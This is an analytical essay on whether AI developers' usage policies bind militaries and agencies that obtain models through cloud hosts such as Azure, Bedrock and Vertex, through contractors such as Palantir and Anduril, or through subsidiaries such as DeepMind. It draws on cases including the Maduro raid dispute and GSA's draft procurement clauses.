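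The 200-fold increase combines the two companies' AI, and AP did not give the starting level, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work OpenAI's models did. The data showed heavy use of transcription tools, translation tools and OpenAI models, but did not identify the models. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military uses Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, and can cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military said its analysts examine targets independently, together with senior officers, and that AI had made its intelligence work more accurate.

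OpenAI's general ban on military use had ended by March 2024, but some restrictions remained. In January of that year, its spokesperson had told The Intercept that the new policy still did not allow anyone to use its tools "for communications surveillance". Sorting intercepted phone calls is communications surveillance, so OpenAI would have had to refuse the Israeli military as a direct customer for this work. If the military used OpenAI's models on Azure to do it, the case for calling that a workaround is stronger than for the Pentagon's tests, because it doesn't depend on how broadly one reads "military and warfare". AP's evidence doesn't quite show that it did, because the officer was describing Azure as a whole, which also includes transcription and translation tools that aren't OpenAI's.

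OpenAI told Mednick and colleagues that it had no partnership with Israel's military, and it had said much the same about Africa Command. That may well be accurate, but a customer that buys from Microsoft doesn't need a partnership with OpenAI to use its models. Microsoft declined to comment. It later enforced its own terms by cutting off some services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit.

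### How Anthropic sells Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds

Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI are technically much like Azure OpenAI, but Anthropic has remained a party to the contract.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, names the seller of each company's models in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Claude is "sold by Anthropic", and anyone who uses it there agrees to Anthropic's commercial terms, in a version dated 18 August 2025. Under these terms:

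- The agreement is between the customer and Anthropic.
- Anthropic's Usage Policy is part of the agreement, and both the customer and the customer's users must comply with it.
- Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users is violating the policy.
- If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that violates the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any damages. The usual cap on liability, twelve months' fees, does not apply to this duty.

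A defence ministry that used Claude on Bedrock to design weapons would therefore break Anthropic's rules, unless Anthropic had granted it an exception. In 2023, a ministry using GPT-4 on Azure for the same purpose would have had to follow only Microsoft's rules.

Anthropic (2024) took the same approach in its Vertex terms of March 2024. The customer paid Google but contracted with Anthropic and accepted its acceptable use policy, as the Usage Policy was then called. If a customer broke the rules, Anthropic could "require that Google suspend" its access. In its Bedrock terms of September 2024, Anthropic (2024) claimed the same power over AWS. These clauses would be of little use unless Anthropic's contracts with Google and AWS oblige them to comply, and those contracts are not public. The 2025 Bedrock terms drop the reference to AWS and allow Anthropic to suspend the customer, though Anthropic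 presumably still needs AWS's help because AWS runs the servers.

The 2024 Bedrock terms also gave Anthropic data on how much each customer used Claude and notifications when someone submitted harmful content, though Anthropic could not read prompts. AWS opened nearly all the models on Bedrock to customers by default in October 2025. Customers must still submit a usage form before they first use Claude, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). A customer can lie on the form, but doing so makes it much harder to claim ignorance of the rules later.

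AWS also sells some models in the Bedrock catalogue itself, under a different kind of contract from the others. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models are "sold by AWS", and the customer accepts each model's licence as an additional term.

### Different contracts on Microsoft's own cloud

Microsoft's current terms allow other companies' use rules on Microsoft Foundry, the platform where it now sells OpenAI's models along with those of other developers. When Microsoft sells xAI's Grok there, it makes the customer accept xAI's acceptable use policy and names xAI as "an intended third-party beneficiary with the right to enforce" it. xAI can therefore enforce that part of the customer's agreement with Microsoft, even though it didn't sign the agreement.

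Meta has the same right for its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. Its conditions forbid uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, also requires customers to bind their own end users to equally protective terms (a flow-down clause) and to immediately cut off anyone who breaks them. The French company Mistral has extra terms too, but its restrictions don't mention military use, and Microsoft does not name it as a beneficiary.

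Microsoft has no entry for OpenAI on that page, which fits its statements that only its own terms apply to Azure OpenAI. An army that used Llama through Foundry to plan an attack would break a promise that Meta can enforce, unless Meta had made an exception for it. If the army used GPT instead, apparently only Microsoft could enforce terms against it.

Customers pay for Claude in Microsoft Foundry through the Azure Marketplace, and the charge appears on their Azure bill, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. But Microsoft stated in its announcement that Anthropic "operates the inference", meaning that Anthropic runs the model, although the computers are in Azure. That would explain why Anthropic's own terms list only Bedrock and Vertex as platforms where the cloud company manages the service. According to an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A, Anthropic's commercial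 terms govern how Anthropic handles prompts and responses. A forum answer is weak evidence about a contract, but if it is right, customers probably accept the Usage Policy too, because Anthropic's standard commercial terms include it. Anthropic should also be able to stop a customer more easily on Foundry than on Bedrock, since it runs the model itself.

Anthropic has accepted a position closer to OpenAI's in another Microsoft product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs can use Claude. Organisations could at first opt in under Anthropic's own commercial terms. In January 2026 Microsoft ended that option and made Anthropic a subprocessor, a supplier that handles data on Microsoft's behalf. Microsoft's Product Terms now apply to the customer. Anthropic's Usage Policy is written to cover the end users of products that integrate Claude, but Copilot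 customers no longer agree to Anthropic's terms when they switch Claude on.

The stakes are lower than on Azure OpenAI, because Copilot is an office assistant and Microsoft did not offer Claude in its government clouds when it made the change. Microsoft's reason was that Claude lacked FedRAMP certification, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Certification would remove that obstacle regardless of what agencies would use Claude for.

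| Model and route | Whose terms the customer accepts | Developer's use rules | Who can suspend the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft's | Do not apply, according to Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's, plus AWS's for the platform | Part of the contract | Anthropic, probably with AWS's help; AWS under its own terms |
| Claude on Vertex AI (2024 terms) | Anthropic's, plus Google's for the platform | Part of the contract | Anthropic, by requiring Google to act; Google under its own terms |
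| Grok and Llama on Foundry | Microsoft's, with extra terms from xAI or Meta | Part of the contract; xAI and Meta can enforce them | Microsoft; the terms give xAI and Meta no separate power to suspend |
| Claude on Foundry | Probably Anthropic's, plus marketplace terms | Probably part of the contract | Probably Anthropic, which runs the model |
| Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft's | Not accepted directly by the customer | Microsoft |

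### Whether the gap comes from hosting or from the licence

These contracts suggest that the gap on Azure comes from the licence. Amazon and Google run Claude on their own servers, but their customers accept Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic can have those customers suspended. xAI can enforce its rules even though Microsoft sells Grok as its own product. A developer's policy can therefore still apply when a host runs the model, and even when the host sells it.

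It is less clear that OpenAI could have obtained such a clause. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). A developer with only one possible host has little bargaining power, whereas Anthropic could make two hosts compete. Microsoft's terms for Llama 4 date from 2025 at the earliest, so they don't prove that Microsoft would have agreed to something similar in 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft may also have settled Microsoft's rights before OpenAI wrote its ban. That would be a weaker excuse for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 with the ban in place, than for older models.

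There is also a reasonable case for letting the host's terms govern everything. A company that uses dozens of models can't easily follow a different policy for each, and the host knows its customers better than the developer does. Microsoft described the change to Copilot as a simplification, and many customers will agree. But the host may want to sell the model for uses the developer forbids, and if only the host's terms apply, any stricter promise the developer made has no effect. Microsoft has advertised Azure OpenAI to armed forces and intelligence agencies for combining and analysing intelligence from many sources, and expects it eventually to be available from headquarters to "the edge", meaning units in the field.

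Hosting makes it harder for a developer to see what customers do. When Microsoft brought the service into its government cloud, it promised agencies that OpenAI would not have access to their training data and that their prompts would stay within Azure Government (*Azure OpenAI service is now available in Azure Government*). Even if OpenAI's policy had been in every customer's contract, OpenAI could not have spotted a violation by reading the prompts. A contract can also give the developer a right to review prompts. Anthropic had no such right on Bedrock or Vertex under an older version of its service terms, but later added one for its "Covered Models". An agency that chose a government cloud to keep its data away from outsiders is likely to resist such a clause, so developers will probably find it easier to extend their rules to a host's customers than to check whether those customers comply.

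### What later deals changed for national security customers

OpenAI now also sells to the Pentagon directly. In June 2025 it announced a pilot with the Defense Department under a contract worth up to $200 million, and by early 2026 it had put a version of ChatGPT on the department's AI platform and agreed to supply classified systems, according to Gizmodo. As a party to these deals, OpenAI can negotiate its own conditions.

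The Azure route expanded in April 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI was authorised for US government work at every classification level. An October 2025 agreement between the two companies let OpenAI offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud, while Microsoft kept its exclusive rights for most other customers.

OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the remaining exclusivity in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership*, OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models until 2032 and no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI therefore no longer earns a commission when an army buys its models on Azure, which weakens the charge that it profits from such sales. But this was at least the third revision of the partnership since the start of 2025, by SiliconANGLE's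 count, and OpenAI could have used any of these negotiations to ask for use rules that bind Microsoft's customers. The published summary of the April deal mentions no such rules, although the full contract may contain some.

The day after the April announcement, AWS began offering OpenAI's latest models on Bedrock to a limited group of customers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) covers security controls, logging and billing, but not whether OpenAI's or AWS's usage policy applies. Bedrock already has both arrangements, since Anthropic sells Claude there and AWS sells Qwen. If OpenAI chose to be the seller, a military customer on Bedrock would have to follow OpenAI's policy, while one using the same model on Azure would not.

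Companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models now need OpenAI's approval. Read literally, that requirement would cover cloud hosts. But OpenAI left existing agreements in force, and Microsoft's licence has six years to run. Unless that licence contains unpublished limits, an agency that OpenAI turns down can still ask Microsoft for the same model.

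## Resellers and defence contractors between the developer and the government

A cloud host sells a model much as the developer made it, while a defence contractor usually sells a finished product, such as an intelligence database or a planning tool, with the model as one component. In both cases, the developer has a contract with the intermediary, which has a separate contract with the agency. A developer's restriction therefore applies to the agency only if the intermediary includes it in that second contract.

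Developers accept working through contractors largely because contractors already have the security approvals and government contracts that developers lack. When Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, both relied on contractors to handle security and procurement requirements, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. A pure reseller such as Carahsoft complicates the arrangement less, because an agency that orders Claude through it still contracts with Anthropic.

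### What can happen to a restriction between the two contracts

Suppose a developer forbids its customers to track people without consent, and a contractor builds the developer's model into software for a border agency. The contractor can pass the restriction on by including it in its contract with the agency. If it doesn't, the developer's contract determines who is at fault for any prohibited tracking. If that contract makes the contractor responsible for what its users do, as OpenAI's does, the contractor is in breach whenever the agency tracks someone without consent. If the contract covers only the contractor's own actions, nobody is in breach and the tracking is a workaround.

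The contractor can also pass on a weaker version of the restriction. It might ask the agency only to use the software lawfully, which would allow any legal tracking. Or it might first negotiate an exception with the developer, which leaves less to pass on.

Governments can also try to change the restriction themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, drafted a clause to do this in March 2026. The contractor would have granted the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", and the clause would have taken precedence over the developer's terms of service, according to the law firm Baker Botts. GSA expected that the developer would often be outside the contract, and defined a "Service Provider" as an entity that provides, operates or licenses the AI system, directly or indirectly,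 "but is not a party to the contract".

Such a clause could not have released the contractor from its promises to the developer, because the developer would not have signed it. Baker Botts noted that a contractor's agreement with the developer may be a click-through form that the contractor can't negotiate. If the border agency had then asked for tracking, the contractor would have had to break one contract by allowing it or the other by refusing, while the agency would have broken neither.

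GSA dropped the broad licence in June, along with a rule that the system must not refuse requests because of the contractor's or developer's own policies. According to another law firm, Jenner & Block, the licence in the new draft extends only to the purposes and scope of work in the contract. But GSA kept a flow-down clause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that GSA's rules on safeguarding government data must bind a language model's whole supply chain, including developers that have no contract with the government. Those rules pass from the agency through the contractor to the developer, whereas a usage policy has to pass from the developer through the contractor to the agency. A clause that does this is no harder to draft, but it may well be harder to negotiate, because the contractor has to ask a paying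 customer to accept a limit.

### How the US government buys AI

The terms an agency accepts also depend on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes five common purchasing pathways in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. Two are named after parts of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases.

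| Pathway | Whose terms are the default | Who can change them |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The seller's standard terms, including its acceptable use policy | The agency can ask for wider rights, but the seller must agree and often wants something in return |
| Add-on to an existing software licence | The terms of the existing agreement | The agency and the software company, usually by renegotiating the whole agreement |
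| Order from a GSA schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals | The master agreement between GSA and the seller | GSA and the seller; the ordering agency has little power to change the baseline |
| Negotiated contract (FAR Part 15) | Whatever the agency and the seller negotiate | Both; the agency has more room here than under the other FAR pathways, but the process is slow and costly |
| Other Transaction agreement, used for research, prototypes and some production | Whatever the parties negotiate; the FAR doesn't apply | Both |

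The government most commonly acquires AI through commercial purchasing. In theory, this makes it "just another customer, albeit a large one", as the Yale Journal on Regulation puts it. Tillipman points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, though many people treated Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon as new and outrageous.

Her point helps whichever company sells to the agency, which in a contractor chain isn't the developer. If an agency buys an intelligence platform commercially, the default terms are those of the platform's maker. They include the developer's usage policy only if the maker put it there, and nothing in Part 12 adds it otherwise.

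The developer can be even further removed from the government when its AI is an add-on to other software. An agency that switches on an AI assistant in its office software does so under terms it may have agreed to years earlier for word processing and email. Changing the rules on AI would probably mean reopening the entire deal, so the default commercial terms usually stay in place. A GSA schedule sets terms for many agencies through one negotiation, so a clause like GSA's March draft would have had far more effect than any single agency's demands.

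Other Transaction agreements let the developer negotiate directly with the government. The Defense Department used them in July 2025 for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic later refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. It could refuse because it was a direct party, whereas a developer may not even see the draft when a contractor negotiates with the agency.

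Two offices in the same department could use the same model under different restrictions because one ordered from a catalogue and the other bought a contractor's product. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but "profoundly inadequate". She is at least as worried about the government, because the fast commercial purchasing routes that make it hard for a company to enforce use restrictions also make it hard for agencies to obtain audit rights, transparency and protection for their data.

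### Claude on Palantir's platform

Palantir makes software that combines and analyses large amounts of data, and sells it to armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defence and intelligence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's AI Platform. The software ran in a secure environment supported by Amazon's cloud division, for which Palantir held Impact Level 6, a Defense Department accreditation that covers secret information. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the company was the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments.

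The companies listed uses such as finding patterns in data, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions when time is short. They promised "responsible application of AI" but didn't mention Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic had introduced exceptions for foreign intelligence work that June. In 2025 Anthropic began supplying versions of Claude built for national security customers, under an addendum that loosened the public policy further. According to Anthropic, the addendum would still have ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

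The contract between Palantir and Anthropic is not public, so outsiders can't check how many of Anthropic's restrictions Palantir had to pass on. An Anthropic spokesperson said in February 2026 that any use of Claude "across government" had to comply with its usage policies, and that it worked closely with its partners to ensure compliance. If that is accurate, Palantir's contracts with agencies should contain the restrictions in some form. But Palantir was unlikely to police them. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company, as a matter of principle, doesn't try to control how the US government uses its technology.

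### The Maduro raid and the disputed conversation

In a raid in early January 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. No Americans died, but Cuba and Venezuela said dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done, or whether the military had accessed it through Palantir. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had accessed Claude through Palantir, but could not say exactly how the military used it.

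Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, wrote that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but in his opinion played no meaningful role in the capture. After talking to people at Palantir, he estimated that language models usually make up 10 to 20 percent of one of the company's custom applications, and often serve to make the software easier to use.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. A senior Defense Department official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official brought up the raid with a senior Palantir executive during one of the companies' regular check-ins. By this account, the executive inferred that Anthropic disapproved, became alarmed that it might resist such uses, and told the Pentagon. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether its software was used in the raid, which suggested "that they might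 not approve if it was". The Journal's sources described a milder exchange, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model.

Anthropic called the account given to Semafor "false". It said it had not discussed the use of Claude for specific operations with the Pentagon. It also said it had not discussed such use with Palantir or any other partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters", or expressed concerns to them. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies and the government still disagreed in March about what had started the dispute.

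The accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic's exception for technical discussions allows for a meeting at which somebody mentioned the raid, and Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, wrote that Anthropic had characterised the inquiry as routine. The accounts do conflict over whether Anthropic showed disapproval. The Pentagon's evidence that it did is an executive's impression. The officials who relayed that impression to reporters weren't in the conversation, and by then they were in a contract dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic also had good reason to deny upsetting its largest defence partner. Without a record of the conversation, an outsider can't say who is right.

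Nobody has reported that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, or that the military broke Anthropic's rules. A source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its policy in all cases. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later complained in a memo that Anthropic had questioned a use "clearly permitted" by its contract with the prime contractor. If both are right, the raid was not a workaround, because Anthropic had agreed to looser rules for national security customers, Palantir's contract reflected them, and the military followed them. However, both sides had an interest in saying the use was allowed, and neither has published the terms.

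Anthropic's two statements are harder to reconcile. It said it works closely with partners to ensure compliance, but also that it does not discuss particular operations with them beyond technical matters. It would have to rely on Palantir or the agency to report a breach on a classified network that it can't monitor. Later in 2026, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. He said he didn't know, according to The Intercept. A developer could require its contractor to report how agencies use the model, but few contractors would want to agree to that after the reaction to one alleged question about Venezuela.

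### The requests that Anthropic refused

Anthropic had enforced a restriction on contractors more clearly a few months before the raid. In September 2025, Semafor's *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) cited two senior officials who said the company had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The contractors wanted to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic would not make an exception. The restriction affected work for the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

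Gizmodo quoted Anthropic's policy at the time as banning the use of Claude to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". The policy also banned using Claude to make determinations on criminal justice applications. Its exceptions for foreign intelligence did not cover a contractor that wanted to monitor people in the United States.

The restriction held because Anthropic could apply it to the contractor before any agency used the product. The contractors asked for permission, presumably because their terms with Anthropic required it, so Anthropic did not need to detect prohibited use or persuade an agency to accept its policy. Anthropic also had unusual bargaining power because, in some cases, its models were the only top-tier ones cleared for top-secret work, available to contractors through Amazon's government cloud. A contractor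 in that position could not simply switch to a competitor.

The officials complained that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, for political reasons, and that its vague wording let it interpret them broadly. The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Albergotti found that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement context, whereas OpenAI banned "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that authorised monitoring was acceptable. A contractor bidding for police work would find OpenAI's rule easier to apply, though people under surveillance might prefer Anthropic's. The officials did not support their claim about political motives with any example of Anthropic granting one agency what it had refused another.

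All of this comes from two anonymous officials who were annoyed with Anthropic, which declined to comment. The officials did not name the contractors, who, based on this account, could have done the same work with another company's model. The officials also might not have known about a contractor that built a surveillance tool without asking.

### OpenAI's choice of contractors

A developer can also control use by choosing which contractors to work with. In autumn 2024 Palantir invited OpenAI to join FedStart, a programme that lets software companies run their products in Palantir's government-approved environment. OpenAI declined and told employees that joining was too risky, according to the Wired report that described the Pentagon's tests on Azure.

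That December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other military equipment, to improve systems that defend against enemy drones. Wired reported that OpenAI told staff the work would be narrow and unclassified. TechRadar describes the deal more broadly, as allowing Anduril to deploy OpenAI's models for national security purposes.

A developer may have reason to refuse a software company and then work with an arms maker. If a contractor may use a model in only one type of product, that limit rules out many of the uses that a usage policy would. Anduril could not offer OpenAI's models for sorting intercepted phone calls under an agreement limited to drone defence. A general platform like Palantir's has no such limit, because the analyst decides what to ask. But Anduril's narrow product is much closer to the use of force. OpenAI's rules still banned developing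 weapons, and the difference between a system that detects a drone and one that helps to shoot it down is not large.

Refusing FedStart also didn't keep OpenAI's technology from Palantir's customers. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft and Palantir had partnered in August 2024, in a deal centred on GPT-4, to offer AI and analytics services to American defence and intelligence agencies in classified environments. OpenAI had declined to supply agencies through Palantir, but Microsoft was still free to do so. As a party to a FedStart deal, OpenAI could at least have asked for its own conditions.

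In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks under its own contract. It kept control of its safety stack and ruled out installing its models directly on military hardware, according to AiNews. OpenAI argued that such controls are easier to enforce than usage prohibitions alone. A developer can also insist on them more easily when it deals directly with the agency rather than through a contractor.

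### Certainty during operations and limits that reach the end user

Defence officials object to developers' limits mainly because they need to know their software will work during an operation. Planners told Albergotti they feared relying on a company like Palantir and then discovering, midway through, that a restriction blocked them from using its product. Ma reported that Michael also feared this after the Venezuela raid, imagining that in the next such fight "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left American personnel at risk. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that one senior official worried about Claude unexpectedly blocking certain applications. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), officials also called it unworkable to argue with Anthropic over individual uses,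 before or after the fact.

Contractors also have reason to share this concern. If a product stops working in an emergency, the agency will blame the company that sold it, even if the cause is a model the company can't repair or a policy it didn't write.

This is a strong argument against models that refuse requests unpredictably, and against developers that want to approve operations one at a time. Michael has said that Anthropic proposed something like case-by-case approval in December 2025, when its leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If so, the Pentagon was right to be alarmed.

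But the argument is much weaker against a specific ban that everyone agreed to before deployment. A contractor that knows from the start that it may not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons can use another model for them, or none, so its customer isn't surprised in the middle of a battle. Vague bans are harder to defend this way, because a contractor can sign one in good faith and learn only later that the developer interprets "surveillance" more broadly.

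Albergotti doubts that suppliers should impose even clear limits. He argues that a fighter jet maker might warn the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain acceleration, but wouldn't demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison partly supports Anthropic, which also says that Claude isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic asks for more than a warning, but Tillipman's account suggests that suppliers and agencies ordinarily negotiate such terms, and that an agency that dislikes them can buy from someone else.

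The Pentagon had trouble doing that in January 2026 because Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael told his podcast hosts that he wanted the redundancy of several suppliers on the same terms. After the dispute, in which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it began replacing Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, Sankar said in October of Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon, "It's already been replaced", and added that the change had no operational impact. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the military can protect itself from one developer's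 restrictions by having alternatives ready, without making every developer abandon its restrictions. Having alternatives also makes each restriction less effective, because a contractor can replace the strictest developer's model with a more permissive one.

The opposing argument is that a limit is ineffective if it binds only the first buyer. If Anthropic forbids Palantir to track people but the agency makes no such promise, Anthropic's rule does little for people whose phone records the agency analyses. Palantir is unlikely to step in, given its attitude to controlling government use.

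A rule that binds only the contractor still sets some limit, since the refused law enforcement requests never got past the first buyer. Such a rule can work when the contractor builds software for a known purpose, because the contractor has to decide whether it may build the product at all. It fails when the contractor sells a general tool and the agency chooses the purpose afterwards. Palantir does both. For a custom application, Anthropic could reasonably rely on its contract with Palantir, provided it required Palantir to disclose the purpose before starting. For a platform on which analysts can ask Claude anything, the agency's contract must also include the restriction, worded specifically enough for an officer to know in advance what it rules out.

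## Subsidiaries and minority stakes

Palantir and Anthropic are separate businesses, so few readers would expect a promise by Anthropic to cover everything Palantir does. A promise's scope is less clear when one company owns all or part of another. AI companies tend to use "we" in their principles, which could mean the company that published them, every company in its group, or the group and all the firms it has invested in.

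### Who "we" is in law

The law treats a company as a person separate from its owners (its "separate legal personality"), so the company signs contracts and owes debts in its own name. The classic English case is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot maker, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares, and his wife and children held the rest. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts, but the House of Lords ruled that only the company owed them.

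A parent company and its subsidiary are legally separate, so one's promises don't bind the other. If a parent announces that it will not supply weapons makers, its subsidiary can still sign a contract with one. A parent with the right to use its subsidiary's technology can also sell it to customers the subsidiary would turn away. Courts sometimes disregard this separation, for instance when somebody uses a company to escape a duty they already owe. That exception rarely helps against an AI developer, because its published rules seldom put a legal duty on the developer itself.

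A parent that owns all the shares in a subsidiary controls it. The parent chooses the directors and can have them adopt its rules, so it can't claim it was unable to stop a sale. A shareholder with 5 percent has only influence. It can vote, complain or sell its shares, but the company can ignore it. It seems fair to hold a parent responsible for whatever it could have forbidden, and a minority investor mainly for the conditions it asked for before investing.

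### DeepMind's condition against military use

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in 2024. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* instead describes the promise as covering "military or weapons purposes". The promise's wording isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have prohibited uses such as surveillance by a civilian police force.

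Whatever the promise said, very few people could have enforced it. If it was in the purchase contract, DeepMind's former shareholders might have been able to sue. DeepMind itself could hardly have sued, because Google owned it and could replace the directors who would have to approve the lawsuit. The employees weren't parties to the deal.

DeepMind's leaders hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used their technology, but it met only once. In 2018 Google replaced it with company-wide AI principles, which did not rule out military customers. DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy in 2021 and failed, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI team. Meanwhile, Google's cloud business built DeepMind's technology into services that it sold to governments and armed forces, including Israel's defence ministry.

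On 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter of protest. They asked their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a body to prevent such access in future. Google told TIME that its Israeli contract, Project Nimbus, was for government ministries that had accepted its terms, and was not directed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory said this statement was "so specifically unspecific" that it left nobody better informed.

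DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. She said that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy legally bound Cloud customers. Both statements could be true and still not address the complaint. The first covered DeepMind's own conduct, but the staff objected to what Google Cloud did with DeepMind's models. The rules for Cloud customers forbade violence but allowed armies as customers. Google employees also said that the company had little insight into how governments used its infrastructure, so it might not have noticed if a customer broke those rules.

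The sales did not break the 2014 promise if the 2018 principles had already replaced it, with the agreement of whoever was entitled to hold Google to it. Otherwise, they probably did, at least morally. Either way, the restriction seems to have faded as Google absorbed the laboratory, without any announcement that staff could have contested at the time.

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who had helped obtain the promise, later defended a much looser standard. After Google dropped its public pledges on weapons and surveillance, he said that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that a project's benefits must substantially outweigh its risks of harm, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). That standard could allow a laboratory to supply an army, which the 2014 condition, as reported, would have prohibited.

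Staff protested again in April 2026, when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, and that the total later reached about a thousand. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

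The following month, two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot on union recognition. About 1,000 DeepMind employees would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by Wired. Winning recognition would give staff an organisation that management has to meet, which the signatories of 2024 didn't have. It would not by itself give them a say over Google's customers, because British law on compulsory recognition covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays.

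### Google Public Sector's Pentagon award

Google sells to American agencies through a subsidiary, Google Public Sector LLC, in Reston, Virginia. When the Pentagon made deals with four AI developers in July 2025, its deal with Google named this subsidiary, not DeepMind. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reproduces the Pentagon's notice, which describes prototypes for national security problems in "warfighting and enterprise domains". The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of the possible $200 million at the start. A contract record on HigherGov shows that the subsidiary also received an order in September 2025 worth up to $3.7 million for cloud services, some of them for secret data.

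In December the Pentagon chose the subsidiary's Gemini for Government for use by its roughly three million civilian and military personnel. Google Cloud said the software would be used for unclassified work, such as summarising policy handbooks and drafting emails. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would also help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Google's employees had protested in 2018 against a project that analysed drone footage.

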